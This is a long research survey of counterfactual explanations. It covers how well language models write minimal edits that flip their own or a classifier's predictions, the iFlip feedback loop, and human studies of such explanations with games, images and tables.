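An overshoot correctly describes a change that would alter the model's decision, but it doesn't show how small a change would be enough. The owner of the 3,000-square-foot house learns that the model would price a mansion above $1.5 million, which she could have guessed, but not that 4,500 square feet would have been enough. Because all four features changed, she may also conclude that the number of bathrooms mattered, just as a reader of "Mary hated the film" may wonder whether the name mattered.

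An undershoot gives the reader false information. Suppose the model outputs 3,500 square feet as the size that would have changed its answer. If the owner relies on this and builds a 500-square-foot extension, the model will still price the house below $1.5 million. In the medical example, a patient might lower his blood pressure to the suggested value and still get a prediction of high risk.

Neither error makes the text less plausible. Houses of 10,000 and 3,500 square feet are both ordinary things to describe, and the template keeps the grammar intact. The false explanation may even be more convincing, since people tend to find a counterfactual more plausible when it is closer to what actually happened.

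Edits that are too small to change the prediction are easier to catch than edits that are larger than necessary. Someone can enter the edited input in a new conversation and see whether the prediction changes. An edit that is too large can pass this test, so finding it requires more runs with smaller edits. Programs such as *iFlip* automate some of this work by using feedback to revise failed edits.

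Mayne and colleagues warn that such explanations could lead people to make bad decisions. The errors make this a reasonable inference, but the study had no participants, so it did not measure effects on decisions or trust.

### Why the models miss the boundary

The pattern held when Mayne and colleagues varied the experiment. Using Llama 3.3 70B and house prices, they tried twenty wordings of each prompt and three other measures of distance. Under each of those measures, validity was 100% with the unconstrained prompt and 12% to 13% with the minimal one. (The comparison's row for Gower's distance shows the same pattern, but it repeats Llama's income results, apparently by mistake.) Making the models' answers more random also changed little.

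If Llama's decision boundary were inconsistent, the task could have been impossible, because an edit that flipped the prediction once might fail the next time. The researchers tested this by asking Llama the income question in fifty wordings. Its predictions varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the failed edits failed under all fifty wordings.

Poor arithmetic doesn't fully explain the failures either. In a separate test, each model had to pick the nearest of four houses by Gower's distance. Models that write out their reasoning were right at least 98% of the time, while the others were right 58% to 72% of the time, so arithmetic may have held the others back. But o3 was right every time, and 60% of its minimal edits to house prices still failed.

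The remaining requirement is that the model predict its own answer. Mayne and colleagues read thirty of the reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote while working on house prices, and the model didn't explicitly try to do this in any of them. In one trace, it wrote that larger homes tend to cost more and chose a smaller one, as if the question were about the housing market. A reasoning trace may not show everything that affects a model's output, so this evidence is only suggestive.

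The researchers then told the model to predict its own answer for at least five candidates, moving closer to the original after each predicted flip and further away after each predicted failure. This barely helped, as validity rose from 21.4% to 23.3% and average excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033.

One of the resulting traces starts with a house of 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and three floors. The model predicted that removing 500 square feet would bring the price below $1.5 million, and gave its "internal model" as the basis. It also did not divide the distance by four as it should have, though this did not change which edit was smallest. The search procedure can't work if the model's predictions of its own outputs are wrong, and the researchers noticed that these predictions were often wrong.

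They suggest that training is the cause. A language model learns to predict text about the world, and later training may reward it for solving problems, but the usual methods never reward it for predicting what it would answer in another conversation.

### Film reviews and sentence pairs

Kalyvas and colleagues tested self-generated counterfactuals on real text and reached a more favourable conclusion about larger models. They used ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model labelled a text, edited it to get the opposite label, and labelled the edited version.

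One task was to label film reviews positive or negative. The other was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, as "an animal is outside" follows from "a dog is running outside". The table gives flip rates for the plain prompt, which included a request for minimal changes but not the model's earlier conversation.

| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3% | 22% |
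| Llama 3B | 44% | 21% |
| Llama 8B | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 3B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen 14B | 81% | 84% |
| Qwen 32B | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 94% |

Across all the prompts, each doubling of model size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the flip rate, but the rise slowed at larger sizes. Llama 70B is a little more than three doublings larger than Llama 8B, so at the average rate its flip rate would be about 37 points higher. With the plain prompt, it was only 2.5 points higher on film reviews and 22 on sentence pairs. Some slowdown is inevitable because a flip rate can't exceed 100%.

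Larger models also made a larger share of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence for the correct label. On film reviews, the average share rose from 33% for the smallest Llama model to 50% for the largest, and from 30% for the smallest Qwen model to 59% for the largest. The size of the edits changed much less, so the larger models were mainly better at choosing what to change.

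Kalyvas and colleagues also tried two other prompts. One kept the first prediction in the conversation. The other asked the model to list the words behind its prediction and then change only those words. In their example, the original review begins "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience". With the plain prompt, the edited review ends in "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". With the list, the model makes three word edits instead of seven. It replaces "dull" and "predictable" with two of the same compliments and changes "failed" to "managed".

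The results below are averages over the twenty combinations of model and task. A higher closeness score means a smaller edit relative to the text's length.

| Prompt | Flip rate | Closeness | Edits within marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62% | 0.75 | 40% |
| Earlier conversation kept | 65% | 0.76 | 43% |
| Important words listed first | 63% | 0.80 | 46% |

Listing the words first gave smaller edits that matched human evidence better. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that it also made the explanations less faithful, meaning that fewer edits flipped the prediction. This is true compared with keeping the conversation, which had the higher flip rate in 13 of the 20 combinations. But compared with the plain prompt, listing the words raised the flip rate in 11 combinations and lowered it in 9.

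The drop in flip rate is clearest in the larger Qwen models. On film reviews, listing the words first raised Qwen 32B's closeness from 0.74 to 0.90 but lowered its flip rate from 92% to 82%. Llama 8B improved on both measures, with closeness rising from 0.70 to 0.86 and the flip rate from 80% to 94%. So smaller edits don't always flip fewer predictions, because a model can also make its edits smaller by changing fewer of the words that don't affect the prediction.

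An explanation that better matches the evidence people point to is not necessarily more accurate, because the model may rely on something else. In the MiCE study, for example, the classifier seemed to follow a review's score over its prose.

### Does a more capable model do better?

Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance, whereas Kalyvas and colleagues found that model size mattered more than anything else they varied. The choice of models explains part of the difference. The smallest model Mayne and colleagues tested has 27 billion parameters, while much of the improvement Kalyvas and colleagues found on film reviews happened below 10 billion. Among their three models above that size, flip rates ranged only from 82% to 96% across both tasks and all prompts.

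Model size can't explain the difference in flip rates, because both studies included a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When asked for minimal edits, Llama 3.3 flipped its own predictions for 10% to 25% of inputs, depending on the table. With the plain prompt, which also asked for minimal changes, Llama 3.1 flipped its predictions for 82% of reviews and 87% of sentence pairs.

Differences between the tasks probably account for most of this gap. A model can flip a prediction about a film review by replacing insults with praise until the verdict is unmistakable, which requires knowledge of language but very little ability to predict its own answers. GPT-4-Turbo flipped 85% to 88% of a separate classifier's predictions on short reviews, about as often as the large Llama flipped its own. No single word reverses a prediction about a house's price, so the model has to predict whether its answer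 changes at 4,000 square feet or at 5,000.

The two studies also measure minimality differently, since closeness compares the edit with the original text and excess distance compares it with the smallest edit that would flip the prediction. A review can keep 80% of its words and still contain many more changes than necessary. If changing "dull" alone would have flipped the prediction in the example above, the three-word edit was larger than it had to be, but a reader couldn't tell this from its closeness score. The high flip rates on text may therefore resemble the unconstrained results on tables, where models crossed the boundary by a wide margin.

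The findings are compatible. Up to a point, larger models are better at writing a text that clearly deserves another label, but there is no evidence that they are better at finding their own decision boundary.

### Tests on newer models

Models released since the table study still make basic mistakes about their own behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school mathematics problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten. When shown both versions and asked whether the edit would change their answer, both models said it would not.

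This is the reverse of an undershoot, in which the model proposes a small edit that does not change its answer. Here the model overlooks a small edit that would have changed it. Both errors occur because the model is wrong about where the boundary between answers lies.

One of the benchmark's nine tasks is to write an edit that changes the model's own output. Zeng and colleagues score each task by how far a model beats a simple rule based on its overall behaviour. For example, if edits change a model's answer in only 5% of cases, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time, so 95% accuracy shows no skill. A score of 0 means the model did no better than the rule, and 1 is the maximum. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average, 0.147, beating several newer models. This average covers all nine tasks, so it does not directly measure how well models write counterfactuals.

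In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied broader behaviour, such as whether a model gives in to pushback or misuses a tool. They found a correlation of only 0.04 between models' direct predictions about themselves and what the models did. Showing the models the exact test items raised it to 0.24. When the researchers asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. The models' answers seem to reflect a general idea of how AI systems behave. More advanced models showed no detectable gain in self-knowledge.

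There is more favourable evidence for explanations that give reasons instead of edits. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer questions and explain their answers. Other language models then predicted how each one would answer a similar question, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

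gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Size helped the weaker models, but the trend disappeared above a modest level of ability. Flip rates on film reviews similarly levelled off among the larger models.

These results are consistent with the failures on tables, because a reason can be useful without being precise. A minimal counterfactual has to give the age at which the prediction changes, but "I predicted heart disease mainly because of his age" helps a reader guess the model's prediction for a much younger man even if neither the reader nor the model can identify that age.

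Reasons can also mislead. For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predicting models guessed wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) includes human participants in a similar test, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes its results as positive. The same design could show whether counterfactuals with larger edits than necessary help people predict a model less well than those with minimal edits.

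### Training models to predict themselves

If models predict themselves badly because nothing in their training rewards it, suitable training should help. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected surprising behaviour from real conversations and measured what changed it. For example, the model Gemma 3 27B misread the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

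They then trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on conversations from a source not in the training data. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the same conversations.

This improvement doesn't seem to come from introspection. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Zeng and colleagues also trained models to predict themselves better, and found no consistent advantage over predictions by other models. But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model's own explanation raised the gain by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer.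 Even if that advantage is real, it is small compared with the errors on the tables.

*Macro* trains a model to write counterfactuals. The model writes several edits of each text, and a program scores them on whether they flip the prediction and how much they change. The model then learns to prefer the best-scoring edit to the worst. In tests on four models and seven languages, this raised the flip rate by 12.55% on average relative to prompting alone, and the edited texts stayed slightly closer in meaning to the originals. For Gemma 3 4B on a topic-labelling task, the flip rate rose from 62% to 68% with no loss of similarity. The conflict between validity and minimality is therefore partly due to models' lack of skill at writing edits, though nearly a third of that model's edits still failed to flip the prediction after training.

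Training models to explain themselves in free text was less successful. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the trained models' explanations helped other models predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confidently worded counterfactuals that were often wrong.

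## Revising an edit until the prediction changes: iFlip

McAleese and Keane recommended combining the natural writing of language models with the more reliable flips of gradient-based programs. In *iFlip*, Yilong Wang, Qianli Wang and Nils Feldhus link a language model to the classifier through a loop:

1. A language model, the generator, receives the original text, its label and a target label, and writes an edit with minimal changes.
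2. The classifier labels the edit. If it assigns the target label, the program returns the edit and stops.
3. If not, the generator receives the failed edit with some feedback and revises it.

The program allows five revisions, so each text gets at most six attempts. Revision k is

x′ₖ = G(x, x′ₖ₋₁, y, y′, feedbackₖ)

where G is the generator, x the original text, y its label and y′ the target. Each revision builds on the previous failure, so changes can accumulate.

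The researchers tried three kinds of feedback: the classifier's confidence in its current label, a list of the words that most influence the classifier, and written criticism. For the written criticism, the generator analyses its own failed edit and suggests improvements, without any information about the classifier's internal workings.

### Stopping at the first success

The researchers also ran the loop without step 2's stopping rule, so that the generator kept revising edits that had already changed the prediction. With OLMo2 7B as the generator and written criticism as feedback, the flip rate on news items fell from 74% to 55%.

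In one example, the first of two sentences describes a man in a robe making designs on dirt ground, and the second describes him doing so outside. The generator had to change the second sentence to contradict the first. Its second attempt, "A man is carefully cleaning a spotless carpet indoors", changed the classifier's label. In the next round, the generator added that a man in a robe was making designs on a dirt ground outside, and the classifier returned to its original label.

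Stopping early protects validity, but it means iFlip never checks whether a smaller edit would have been enough. MiCE does check, by trying to mask fewer words after a success. When iFlip continued after a success, its prompts for confidence and important words also asked the generator to bring the edit closer to the original. The generator was bad at this. On film reviews with confidence feedback, the flip rate fell from 96% to 68% and embedding similarity fell from 0.81 to 0.77. On news, similarity rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.54, but the flip rate fell from 78% to 51%. This fits Mayne and colleagues' finding that language models are poor at finding the smallest edit that changes a prediction.

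A program could avoid these losses by keeping every version that flipped the prediction and returning the one closest to the original text. Extra rounds could then shorten the edit without making it invalid.

### Results on reviews, news and sentence pairs

The researchers explained BERT classifiers on three tasks. IMDb contains film reviews, and AG News contains short news items on world affairs, sports, business, or science and technology. Each SNLI example pairs one sentence, the premise, with another, the hypothesis, and the classifier decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The generator could edit either sentence.

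Three of the five rival methods work by prompting large language models:

- FIZLE comes from Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues' *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024). The comparison uses its plain version, a single prompt that asks for a minimal edit.
- CGG, which Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025) present in *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*, gives the model some example edits and the most important quarter of the words.
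- Causal What-Ifs, by Narendra and Chatterjee, has the model revise its own edits repeatedly, without feedback from the classifier or a rule for stopping early. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) uses the same method to produce inputs for fairness tests.

The other two rely on smaller, older language models. They are Polyjuice and BAE, an adversarial attack that replaces words using BERT.

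The table gives results with Llama 3.3 70B as the generator. Each cell shows the flip rate, then the similarity to the original.

| Method | Reviews | News | Premise edited | Hypothesis edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 92%, 0.87 | 42%, 0.71 | 40%, 0.90 | 53%, 0.93 |
| CGG | 89%, 0.87 | 53%, 0.69 | 31%, 0.85 | 27%, 0.94 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92%, 0.79 | 64%, 0.46 | 37%, 0.82 | 42%, 0.90 |
| iFlip, written criticism | 99.6%, 0.90 | 90%, 0.53 | 57%, 0.82 | 68%, 0.86 |

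The researchers report that, on average across all their experiments, iFlip raised validity by 57.8% and lowered similarity by 8.3% relative to the five rivals. Similarity fell more on news. Compared with FIZLE, iFlip raised the flip rate on news from 0.416 to 0.900, but similarity fell from 0.707 to 0.527, a drop of about 25%. The researchers explain that changing a news item's topic usually means changing several people, organisations and events.

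On reviews, iFlip did better than FIZLE on both measures, but the revision loop contributed little. Llama needed an average of only 0.01 revisions per review, so nearly all its first attempts worked. The advantage probably comes mainly from the wording of the first prompt, which includes a hint about the task.

The comparison on news is also uneven, because iFlip gets six attempts and FIZLE gets one. If each FIZLE attempt had an independent 41.6% chance of success, six attempts would produce at least one flip in 96% of cases. The attempts would not be independent, since some texts are harder than others, but plain prompting with six attempts would still be a fairer comparison. Its edits might also stay closer to the original, because each attempt would start from the original text.

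### When the classifier rejects a correct edit

The loop judges each edit by the classifier's label, so it can reject an edit that a person would accept. In one SNLI example, the generator had to edit the premise to contradict the hypothesis "The girl is outside". Its first attempt put the girl inside with her pink scooter, which is a contradiction, but the classifier didn't label it as one. The generator kept rewriting, and in the fourth round, with the girl still indoors, the classifier predicted entailment, meaning that the premise implies she is outside. The study's flip rate counts any change of label, so this would count as a flip even though the new label was clearly wrong and wasn't the target.

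The first attempt was already informative for someone investigating the classifier, because it exposed a mistake. The loop discarded it and searched for wording that would change this particular classifier's prediction.

A second classifier, RoBERTa, gives some idea of how often this matters. The researchers had RoBERTa label the edits that Llama had revised against BERT. On news, iFlip kept most of its lead, changing RoBERTa's prediction 78% of the time against 35% for FIZLE. On sentence pairs, FIZLE did better, with its edits to the premise changing RoBERTa's prediction 76% of the time against 62% for iFlip. Even when iFlip revised its edits against RoBERTa directly, it did no better than FIZLE on these pairs, with 73% against 76% for premises and about 82% each for hypotheses. Many of the FIZLE edits that failed to change BERT's prediction may therefore have been good edits that BERT misjudged.

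### How much the feedback helps

To find out what the feedback contributes, the researchers ran the loop without it and with misleading versions of it. In one version, they told OLMo2 that randomly chosen words were important. In another, they listed the least important words. The importance scores come from SHAP, a method that estimates each word's contribution to a prediction. The table gives the flip rates.

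| Feedback | News | Premise edited |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 51% |
| Random words | 79% | 67% |
| Least important words | 77% | 61% |
| Most important words | 80% | 59% |
| Classifier's confidence | 78% | 66% |
| Written criticism | 74% | 64% |

Random words worked almost as well as the important ones on news, and better on premises. The loop with no feedback reached 74% on news, compared with 31% for FIZLE with the same generator. Most of iFlip's gain on news seems to come from retrying and checking the result.

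Giving the language model the most important words instead of the least important ones raised the flip rate by only about 1%, with 11% less editing, averaged over four ways of finding important words. The researchers suspect that this kind of feedback is weak because language models often rephrase whole sentences instead of changing only the listed words. An edit guided by important words may therefore also change words that didn't matter to the classifier.

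Written criticism was the most effective feedback overall across the three generators, though not for OLMo2 on news. It was also slow, with OLMo2 taking 17.9 hours to process the news items, compared with 7.3 hours using confidence feedback.

### One inserted word and a rewritten news item

The instructions for the study's human raters include an edit that changes the predicted topic by inserting "sports" to make the phrase "lower profits this sports quarter". This small edit is easy to follow because only one word could have caused the change. But the phrase makes no sense, because a "sports quarter" is not a period for which companies report profits.

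A real iFlip output has the opposite problem. The original news item reports that Gold Fields, a mining company, won an appeal in its fight against a hostile $7.1 billion takeover by Harmony Gold. The classifier labelled it business, and the target label was world affairs. In the first revision shown, Gold Fields "won a global appeal" to address international concerns, and the United Nations became involved, but the classifier still predicted business. The prediction changed after the next revision, which removed Harmony and described "widespread discussion on the world stage" about mining and international stability.

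The final version is grammatical, and the researchers consider it more complete and realistic than the one before. It is less absurd than "sports quarter", but it is hardly a believable news report. It leaves out what the company won and from whom, and it repeats the idea of "world" in almost every phrase. It also keeps little of the original beyond the company's name and the word "appeal", so a reader can't tell whether the flip came from removing the takeover, adding the United Nations or repeating words such as "global".

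The United Nations appears in both versions, so mentioning it was not enough to change the prediction while the text still named Harmony and described a legal appeal.

### Three raters and ten news items

Three people proficient in English rated the edits that CGG, FIZLE and iFlip (with written criticism) made to ten news items. They scored the edits from 1 to 6 on *completeness* (whether the edit sufficiently explains the classifier's decision), *satisfaction* (whether it shows how to reach a different outcome) and *feasibility* (whether the change is realistic and practical).

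| Method | Completeness | Satisfaction | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 2.83 | 2.67 | 2.80 |
| FIZLE | 3.27 | 2.93 | 3.40 |
| iFlip | 5.10 | 5.13 | 4.83 |

The satisfaction scores probably reflect mainly whether the edit changed the prediction. An edit that leaves the prediction unchanged can't show how to reach a different outcome, and raters are instructed to give such edits low scores. The example in the instructions changes "international security" to "international sports security", which leaves the label at world affairs. The recommended score is 1 or 2 because the change is too minor to alter the topic.

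Flip rates alone could produce a gap of about this size. Suppose raters had ignored the wording and given 5.5 to every edit that flipped the prediction and 1.5 to every edit that didn't. With Llama's flip rates on news, iFlip would average 5.1, FIZLE 3.2 and CGG 3.6. iFlip also has a large lead in the real ratings, although FIZLE scores higher than CGG there.

The completeness scores have a similar problem. Under the instructions, raters should also give a 1 or 2 to an edit about diplomatic meetings that briefly mentions technology, because the text is still mainly about politics. Raters who follow this advice will favour edits that change the whole topic, so their scores can't show that readers naturally prefer large edits to small ones.

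Feasibility comes closest to plausibility. In the instructions, "Apple Inc. won the World Cup" gets a low score because a company can't win the tournament, even though the edit flips the prediction. iFlip scored 1.43 points higher than FIZLE for feasibility, so raters may have found its texts more realistic. But a rater who has just given a failed edit two low scores may be inclined to give it a third. Some failed edits were also unrealistic in themselves. For example, FIZLE described IBM as a "tennis giant", and the classifier still labelled the text science and technology.

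The printed ratings for one item hint that raters cared about more than whether an edit changed the prediction. FIZLE turned a Senate tax bill into a sports story that began "Sports fans are approval of tax relief bill", and the prediction changed to sports. The raters gave it 3, 3 and 5 for satisfaction, well below iFlip's usual score. However, the same record wrongly lists FIZLE's edit as having failed to change the prediction and CGG's edit of the bill as having succeeded. If the raters saw these labels, they may have given FIZLE lower scores because its edit was mislabelled.

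Three language models acting as judges also rated iFlip higher, with an average satisfaction score of 4.47 against about 3.1 for each rival. Their prompt stated whether each edit had flipped the prediction, so their scores can't separate success at flipping it from good writing either.

The study was small, but chance in the choice of news items is unlikely to explain iFlip's lead in satisfaction. Even if each of the ten items counts as only one independent observation, iFlip's lead of 2.2 points over FIZLE is more than three times the standard error of about 0.65. The difference of 0.26 between FIZLE and CGG could easily be due to chance. The raters agreed closely on satisfaction, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But there were only three raters, all following the same instructions, so their agreement is weak evidence of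 how other readers would react. The researchers list the study's small scale as a limitation.

A better test of naturalness would include only edits that flipped the prediction and would hide the labels from raters. To test whether the edits are easy to follow, researchers could ask readers which change caused the flip, then rerun the classifier to check their answers.

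## What people prefer in games, images and tables

The *iFlip* raters judged edits that differed in size, realism and success, so we can't tell from their scores which of these mattered to them. Studies that didn't use text have separated some of these factors. Their participants fed imaginary aliens, redrew digits or compared columns of a table.

Some of the findings may still apply to text, such as those on whether people learn more from a small change or a typical example. Findings on how large a good edit should be probably don't, because a program can alter hundreds of pixels without anyone noticing, whereas a reader can see every changed word.

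### Feeding aliens

Kuhl and colleagues compared the closest counterfactual with one restricted to examples in the training data, a common way to make counterfactuals plausible in the computational sense. In their game, the Alien Zoo, the player looks after a pack of ten aliens. In each of twelve rounds, the player feeds them up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack grows on a good diet and shrinks on a bad one. After every second round, the player sees the last two diets next to diets that would have worked better.

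Players don't know the rule that determines how fast the pack grows. More leaves of plant 2 speed up growth, but only if the diet also has one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 have no effect. A decision tree, a model made of if-then rules, learned to predict growth from a sample of diets. The sample had gaps so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ.

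Suppose a player chooses three leaves of plant 2 and three of plant 4. The closest counterfactual might remove one leaf of plant 4. If the resulting diet is not in the training data, a counterfactual restricted to that data must be a different diet, which might also add leaves of plants 1 and 3.

Kuhl and colleagues predicted that players would learn more from the restricted counterfactuals, because these would give a better picture of the underlying data. They also expected players to find the restricted counterfactuals more useful. They recruited 100 people online and excluded 26 who had rushed, failed attention checks or kept giving the same answers. This left 40 players who saw the closest counterfactuals and 34 who saw the restricted ones.

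Contrary to the prediction, players who saw the closest counterfactuals had larger packs by the end. The gap was 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 (p = 0.012) and 1.10 in round 12 (p < 0.001). The difference between the groups changed significantly across the game's rounds (p = 0.017), but this effect was small (partial eta squared = 0.029). The groups' average pack sizes over all rounds did not differ significantly (p = 0.112), and both groups made their choices equally fast.

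The survey after the game showed no significant differences. The first two rows of the table give the average number of plants, out of five, that players classified correctly. The other rows give average agreement with statements about the explanations.

| Survey item | Closest | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants matter | 2.85 | 3.21 |
| Which plants don't matter | 3.13 | 3.18 |
| The feedback was helpful | 3.70 | 3.64 |
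| I could make use of it | 3.78 | 3.61 |
| It would help other players | 3.75 | 3.65 |

Random answers would get 2.5 plants right. The players with the larger packs did no better than chance at saying which plants mattered, while the other group did better than chance. The closest counterfactuals helped people play better, but there is no sign that they made people better at describing the rule.

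Each round multiplies a player's pack by a growth rate between 0 and 2, so a small, constant advantage turns into a large gap. If one player's pack grew by 20% a round and another's by 10%, they would have 12 and 11 aliens after the first round but about 89 and 31 after the twelfth. The widening gap therefore doesn't prove that one group was learning faster.

Players could also improve by copying the suggested diets. The feeding page showed their previous diet, so a suggestion to remove one leaf would be easier to remember and apply than one that changed four plants. A final test without feedback might have separated copying from understanding, but the game didn't have one.

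Kuhl and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Players may have found the closest diets more plausible because these resembled the diets they had just chosen. A near miss may also have motivated them to try harder, and players in the other group may have found the larger differences tiring to process. The experiment can't show which of these explanations are right, and the researchers call for larger studies to confirm the result.

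### Correcting digits and drawings

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) examined whether people make the smallest possible change when they create counterfactuals themselves. They gave participants images that a neural network had labelled wrongly, such as a handwritten 5 that it had labelled as a 3. Participants knew both labels and used a simple drawing tool to add or erase parts of the image, "to help the program correctly label the image as a 5".

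The main experiment used 50 misclassified digits and 42 computer science students. Half of the students received the instruction above, and the other half had to make "the smallest possible changes needed". In a pilot study, five more students edited 30 quick sketches of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas. The researchers then ran four programs on the same images. Min-Edit follows Wachter and colleagues' method. CEM-PN and VLK are also designed to keep the edited image similar to real ones, and VLK moves it towards typical members of the target class. Revise searches latent space.

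The students' edits to the digits were significantly larger than those of Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK. Revise's edits were about as large as the students' or larger, depending on the measure. The students who had to make the smallest possible changes edited less than the other students, but still more than the programs designed to make small edits.

The researchers measured size in two ways:

L1 = Σ |Iᵢ − I′ᵢ|  and  L2 = √( Σ (Iᵢ − I′ᵢ)² )

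Here Iᵢ and I′ᵢ are the brightness of pixel i before and after editing. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, drawing a line that changes 20 pixels from 0 to 1 gives an L1 distance of 20 and an L2 distance of about 4.5. Changing 400 pixels by 0.01 each gives an L1 distance of 4 and an L2 distance of 0.2. By both measures, a faint change across half of a small image is therefore a smaller edit than a short visible line.

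In the pilot study, the network labelled a helicopter as a mushroom. People added rotor blades, while Revise produced nothing and the other programs changed a few pixels so slightly that the image looked the same. When the network labelled an unfinished pizza as a mushroom, people filled in the missing parts.

Delaney and colleagues also measured how typical the edited images were of the class people were aiming for. Each cell below gives the score for digits, then the score for drawings. Higher scores are better.

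| Edits made by | Network's confidence | Usefulness as training examples | Similarity to real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62, 0.34 | 43%, 41% | 0.04, 0.00 |
| CEM-PN | 0.59, 0.19 | 43%, 41% | 0.04, 0.00 |
| VLK | 0.66, 0.31 | 49%, 46% | 0.08, 0.06 |
| Revise | 0.33, 0.16 | 46%, 49% | 0.32, 0.12 |
| People | 0.94, 0.71 | 50%, 56% | 0.06, 0.05 |

The first measure, confidence, is an average over many runs in which the researchers switched off random parts of the network. For the second measure, they trained a simple classifier on the edited images alone and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the same number of typical examples. The third measure compares how crowded the space is around an image with how crowded it is around the image's ten nearest neighbours.

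People's edits had a large lead only in the network's confidence, partly because a program that looks for the smallest edit that changes the network's classification stops just past the decision boundary, where confidence is necessarily low. On the second measure, people's digits were less than one point ahead of VLK's, and on the third, both VLK and Revise scored higher than people. A further test supports the researchers' conclusion better. It compared how training on an edited image would change the network with how training on a typical member of the class would. By that measure, people's edits were closest to the typical examples for both digits and drawings.

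The researchers averaged everyone's edits of an image into one before scoring it. An averaged image is never further from the original than the individual edits are on average, so people's edits were, on average, at least as large as reported. But averaging also removes individual quirks, which may have made the result look more typical of its class than any one person's drawing.

Delaney and colleagues write that people "prefer" explanations based on typical examples, but the students in their experiment made edits and never chose between finished ones. The experiment shows what people produce when someone asks them to help a program. It doesn't show whether they would want to receive such an edit as an explanation.

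The task also differs from most work on text. The handwritten 5 really was a 5, so the students were making its true label more obvious. The equivalent for text would be to take a negative film review that the classifier had labelled positive and make it more clearly negative. The edit in "John hated the film" instead changes the true label.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Players of the game knew nothing about alien diets, while everyone who edited a digit knew what a 5 looks like. This difference could matter because, as Kuhl and colleagues point out, all diets seem equally likely to a beginner. Restricting the suggestions to real examples can't make them more believable to someone who doesn't know what real examples look like.

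Other experiments confirm that such knowledge changes how people use explanations. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared two groups who saw the same cases under different names. One group saw an app that predicts whether a person is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The other group's app predicts whether a chemical is safe to handle, with units of alcohol renamed as pH and a full or empty stomach as a technical rating. In the first experiment, 177 people read explanations of 16 decisions and then predicted the app's decision in 16 new cases. They were right 66% of the time about alcohol and 56% about chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing. The alcohol group, whose subject was more familiar, also found the explanations more helpful.

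When Celar and Byrne made every decision and explanation wrong, the pattern reversed, and participants rated the explanations as less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals. Most people know that drinking on an empty stomach doesn't keep a driver under the limit, but few can tell whether a rating called EC10 makes a chemical safe. In an experiment with 96 people, Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, also found large differences between those who judged explanations about familiar digits and those who judged explanations about the digits of Kannada, an Indian script.

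Neither study compared small edits with large ones. Celar and Byrne's counterfactuals named one feature and a direction but no amount, as in "if she had drunk more units of alcohol". Their results make it likely that an implausible edit bothers experts more than beginners, which fits the central-bank staff's complaints. The results don't show that experts learn more from large edits. A direct test would give the Alien Zoo's two kinds of counterfactual to people playing the game with foods they know.

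The two tasks also had different goals. A player who wants to find out which leaves matter benefits from a diet that differs in only one of them. A student helping a program recognise a 5 has no reason to stop while the digit is still ambiguous. In a 2024 abstract of their study, Delaney and colleagues also propose "explanation goals" to explain why people and programs edit differently. This account fits the sizes of the edits, but it fits the Alien Zoo survey less well. If the closest diets had helped players isolate the plants that mattered, those players should have been better at naming them, and they were not.

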